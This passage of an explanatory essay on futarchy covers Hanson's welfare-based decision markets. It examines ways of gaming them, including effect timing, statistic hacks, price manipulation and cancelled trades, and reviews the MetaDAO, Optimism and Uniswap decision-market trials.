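Since this sum never ends, the agencies would have to keep calculating it every year, under the current definition and every earlier one. Hanson gives two alternatives. One counts welfare over the next twenty years, then adds a weight times welfare as the government will define it at that point. The other combines this year's welfare with total welfare as the government will define it next year. *Who/What Should Get Votes?* gives an example of the second rule with a weight of 2% on the coming year and 98% on everything after it, equivalent to a discount rate of 2%. Later generations can then change what counts as welfare, and even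 the discount rate. In this example, half of the weight falls more than 34 years ahead, so today's bets would depend heavily on future definitions of welfare.

Nobody can hold a bet on an endless sum until it settles, so traders would usually take their profits by selling to other traders. Hanson proposes that they stake index-fund shares or inflation-indexed bonds instead of cash, so that their stakes earn a return while they wait.

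The blogger Paul Hewitt doubted that traders could forecast welfare over twenty years, during which governments would adopt many other policies. He noted that one analysis of long-term markets had examined prices only 30 days before settlement. In *Hewitt on Futarchy*, Hanson replies that forecasts get worse the further ahead they look but never become worthless. He argues that markets need only do better than existing institutions, where people have little incentive to look far ahead. He agrees that the comparisons favouring markets cover fairly short periods.

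A decision depends only on the difference between two forecasts, so errors that affect both equally don't change it. But a single policy may change national welfare by less than the ordinary noise in prices. Hanson therefore suggests using the national market to approve general rules, such as a rule for deciding on all sports stadiums, and judging each stadium by a narrower measure such as regional welfare.

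### Early gains and late costs

People can game a futarchy by manipulating when a policy's effects appear, the statistic that settles the bets, or the market price before the decision is made. Measuring welfare over a longer period helps most against manipulation of timing.

Suppose a government can sell a toll road and spend the proceeds. The sale raises welfare by 2 in each of the first three years, then lowers it by 1 in each of the next seventeen because the government no longer collects the tolls. The table shows the total effect on measured welfare, assuming each year's effect occurs at the end of that year.

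| Years counted | Plain sum | Discounted at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +6 | +5.4 |
| 9 | 0 | +1.1 |
| 10 | −1 | +0.4 |
| 11 | −2 | −0.1 |
| 20 | −11 | −4.3 |

Traders who forecast correctly would approve the sale under a three-year measure and reject it under a twenty-year one. A 5% discount rate (a γ of about 0.95) delays the point at which the total turns negative by only about two years. The twenty-year total turns positive only when the discount rate reaches about 12.8%, far above the few percent that Hanson suggests.

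A fixed window still has an end that people can exploit. Under a twenty-year measure, the government could sell only the tolls from year 21 onwards and spend the money now, and none of the cost would count. A discounted sum over all future years avoids this problem but gives distant losses little weight. At a 5% discount rate, a loss in year 50 counts for 9% of its size, compared with 37% at 2%.

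Some late harms go unmeasured however long the window is. If a policy carries a small risk of destroying humanity, traders have no financial reason to allow for it, because nobody would be left to settle the bets if it happened. Hanson suggests that the agencies could later estimate how likely destruction had been and include that estimate in the welfare measure.

### The statistic that settles the bets

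Traders earn money by forecasting measured welfare, so they will support a policy that raises the statistic without improving anybody's life. GDP, for example, counts paid childcare but not parents' care for their own children. Suppose a scheme encourages parents to look after each other's children for pay. Setting it up costs 3 in the first year, and from year four it adds 0.5 a year to measured GDP, although the children receive no more care. The total is −3 over three years and +5.5 over twenty. The longer window would stop the sale of the toll road, but it makes this multi-step hack worthwhile.

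Hanson notes that economists have explored adding unpaid work at home to GDP. That would close this gap, but legislators have to notice each gap before they can close it.

Officials could also falsify the figures. A longer window dilutes a brief falsification, since one false year makes up a third of a three-year average but only a twentieth of a twenty-year one. It doesn't dilute a lasting change in how the agencies calculate welfare, and it leaves more time for somebody to bring one about. Hanson's main safeguard is to have several agencies calculate welfare separately and use the median. He would also forbid markets to approve policies that substantially change how welfare is measured.

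He thinks a trader is unlikely to bias a decision by planning to falsify the statistic. She would have to falsify it under one policy but not the other, and either bet heavily herself or convince wealthy traders that she would falsify it. This seems right for an outsider, but it is less convincing for a ministry that would run the adopted policy and report its results for twenty years.

People can also change the result by redefining welfare. Legislators need some power to do this because the original measure may contain mistakes. Hanson would let a second market veto a policy if traders expect it to lower welfare under the definition the government will use a year later. He concedes that this could favour representatives with private knowledge of coming changes. The problem is larger under the rules that leave much of the measure to later legislators. If traders expected a future government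 to stop counting lost tolls, they might approve the sale of the road today.

The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz proposes instead settling the bets by whether people later approve of the decision. In his "predictocracy", as Hanson explains in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*, decisions follow the market's forecast of that approval. Judging a decision later would let people see more of the damage, but would also give interested parties longer to win them over.

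### Pushing the price during the decision

A company that wants to buy the toll road could bid up the asset that pays if the sale goes ahead. Hanson expects this to fail on average, because other traders can profit by selling the asset to the company at too high a price. A manipulator moves the price only if other traders think she may know something and misjudge how hard she is trying to move it. They should overestimate this about as often as they underestimate it, so she adds noise but no systematic bias. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a model in which manipulation can even improve prices, because the chance to profit from the manipulator's losses gives other traders a reason to research the question.

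Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in a 2006 laboratory experiment. Traders bought and sold an asset that could take one of three values. Half of them learned one value it would not take and the rest learned the other, so together they had enough information to work out the true value. In some sessions, certain traders also earned more if the price was high. These traders made higher offers, but the others adjusted the prices they were willing to trade at, and the market price was no less accurate.

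*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea and Porter, 2008) describes another experiment, in which some traders had a stake in what outside observers would forecast from the prices. These traders tried to manipulate the market, but there was no evidence that this made the observers' forecasts less accurate.

The field experiment by Rasooly and Rozzi is less reassuring. They pushed prices up in some markets and down in others, which opened a gap of 10 percentage points between the two groups, and only about a quarter of that gap closed in the first week. Traders in the laboratory could allow for a bias they had reason to expect, but users of the website did not know that anyone was pushing the prices.

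The markets were also small, with 27 traders on average, and the researchers included only those where a push cost no more than about $2. Hanson argues that a market with real influence over policy would grow larger, because interested parties on both sides would put money into it. The experiment doesn't test that argument, but it suggests that a modest, plausible push can last long enough to affect a decision.

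Even a failed manipulation can do harm if officials decide how much to trust the prices. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) found that managers who merely suspected manipulation relied too little on prices and chose worse policies. Hanson's automatic rule avoids this problem, but it also leaves no official who could overrule a false price.

As with Polymarket's Bitcoin contract, the best protection against brief manipulation is to use an average price. Suppose a policy passes if its average price is at least 3% above the status quo price, and the two would be equal without manipulation. A manipulator who acts only in the last tenth of the period has to hold the price 30% too high. If she acts throughout, she only has to hold it 3% too high, but she has to keep trading against everyone who notices. Hanson's example of a cautious rule requires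 a clear price difference on average in each of two consecutive weeks.

A longer welfare window does not make the price harder to manipulate and may make it easier. The manipulator gets the policy she wants at once, while the traders who bet against her have to tie up their money for years before they can collect.

### When cancelled trades reward a false price

A trader who doesn't care which policy wins may also have a reason to distort prices. *Carroll Mechanisms* cites Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who showed that in some decision markets a fully informed trader can profit by getting a worse option chosen.

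Suppose road A would bring welfare of 0.55 and trades at that price, while road B would bring 0.50 but trades at only 0.30. A trader knows that B is undervalued, but if the government builds A, the exchange will cancel her bets on B. So she buys B until its price reaches 0.45 and sells A until its price falls to 0.40. If nobody corrects the prices in time, the government builds B, and she makes between 5 and 20 cents on each B asset she bought. She loses nothing by selling A below its value, because the exchange cancels those trades.

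The usual remedy, described in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), is to choose the policy partly at random, so that every bet has some chance of counting. But the government must then sometimes adopt a policy that traders expect to be worse. If that policy is hard to reverse, the country may have to keep it for twenty years.

Critics also dispute whether these prices measure what a policy causes. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that no payment rule can both reward traders for causal knowledge and let the government act on it. For example, if a government is more likely to build a monument during a boom, welfare will tend to be higher when it builds one, even if the monument has no effect on it. A delay before the decision makes this problem worse when it gives new information time to influence the choice. Hanson therefore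 wants a short, clearly specified decision period, which conflicts with averaging prices over a long time to resist manipulation. Waiting longer to measure welfare doesn't resolve the dispute, because the agencies can only measure it under the policy the government adopted.

### Decisions by token price

A company can use its share price instead of defining welfare. Hanson imagines a firm whose board must dismiss the chief executive if traders clearly value the shares more highly without him. MetaDAO, a project on the Solana blockchain, uses a similar rule for online organisations that issue their own tradable tokens.

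Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives the example of a proposal to cut an organisation's token rewards by 70%. Traders deposit money and receive two versions of it, one for a "pass" market and one for a "fail" market. The proposal goes ahead if the average price in the pass market is at least 3% higher than in the fail market, and only trades in the winning market count. According to Alea Research, each organisation can choose the trading period, the threshold and how sensitive the average is to price changes.

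Once the decision is final, traders can sell their tokens before anyone measures welfare, so the effective horizon is only as long as the token's buyers look ahead. As in Stein's model of companies, damage that buyers can't foresee doesn't lower the price. *where are all the decision markets* adds that a trader can be right about a decision and still lose money because the token falls for an unrelated reason. A shorter trading period reduces this risk but gives other traders less time to correct a false price.

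Averaging the price over a longer period makes manipulation harder only if enough people are watching throughout. Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* observes that most people trade late, while the average gives early and late prices the same weight. A manipulator could therefore push the price at the beginning, when few people are trading against her.

Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* reports that MetaDAO had run 15 proposals and fought off several hostile ones. This shows that some attacks fail, but the record would not include any that succeeded unnoticed.

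*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that proposers can raise the pass price without creating matching value for token holders. For example, a proposal could commit an organisation to buying back tokens at an inflated price just after it passes. Traders who expect to sell in time will pay more for the token, while those who keep it bear the cost. The article concludes that people have to review proposals before trading begins, although reviewers could let through their own harmful proposals and block proposals from others.

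### Locked value after twelve weeks

Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes a 2025 trial with a fixed horizon and a measured outcome. The blockchain network used a decision market to choose five of 22 projects for grants, while its Grants Council chose five from the same list. Each selected project received one grant of 100,000 OP, the network's own token, even if both methods chose it.

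Forecasters estimated how much each project's "total value locked" would rise after 84 days if it received a grant. Total value locked is the dollar value of users' deposits in a project's software. The window was 84 days because the launch had slipped from February to mid-March and the results had to be ready by the end of the governance season on 12 June. Its length had nothing to do with how long the grants would take to work.

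The 430 forecasters bet with play tokens, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. In its original plan, Optimism promised real OP rewards to the best forecasters and gave more play tokens to people who had participated in its governance.

The market's five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's top five. Most of the difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point below its cut-off. The forecasters also chose the worst performer of all the selected projects. Two projects were on both lists, so the comparison depends on only three choices from each side.

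The forecasts were far too high. Forecasters expected their five chosen projects to gain about $239 million in total, but the actual gain was about $31 million, according to a comment on the findings. They expected their first choice, Rocket Pool, to gain $59 million, but its measured value stayed at zero. Optimism suggests that people exaggerated because they had no real money to lose and could influence who received a grant. The grants were real and arrived within weeks, whereas a forecaster who had pushed a price too high would lose only play tokens, and not until June.

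A commenter who had taken part on the council's side objected that the council had received little more than a list of names. The commenter also argued that a random selection would have been a better comparison. Optimism replied that the council had been free to follow its usual application process.

Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* examined whether the grants had caused the growth. It compared projects on either side of the market's cut-off, because the projects ranked fifth and sixth had almost identical forecasts but only the fifth received a grant through the market. Recipients seemed to grow more, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for each project's earlier growth. The forecasters may have picked projects that were already doing well, but the sample of 22 projects may also have been too small to detect a real effect.

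Locked value is also easy to raise for a short time. Optimism used the average over the last seven days. At an interest rate of 5% a year, borrowing $10 million and depositing it for those seven days would have cost about $9,600 and raised the result by $10 million. If the average had covered all 84 days, the same increase would have cost about $115,000. Optimism doesn't report that anyone did this, but a late measurement can still be cheap to manipulate if it covers only a few days.

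Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, ran a similar trial with real money in July 2025. Under the plan in its *About the Conditional Funding Markets (CFM) category*, trading would run from 7 to 11 July and the bets would settle 30 days later, based on the projects' locked value.

Schreder (2025) reports in *Builder Update #34* that 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000, and a lending project called Morpho won the $100,000 grant. Its locked value reached $207 million, 11.8% above the forecast. The forecast was much more accurate than Optimism's, but the trial used real money as well as a shorter horizon, and it tested the forecast for only one project. Schreder also mentions problems with insiders taking part. Insiders know a project's plans, which can make prices more accurate, but they may also be able to bring in deposits before the bets settle. A 30-day measure gives them less time to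 do this than Optimism's 84-day one, but it also ends before anyone can see whether the deposits last.
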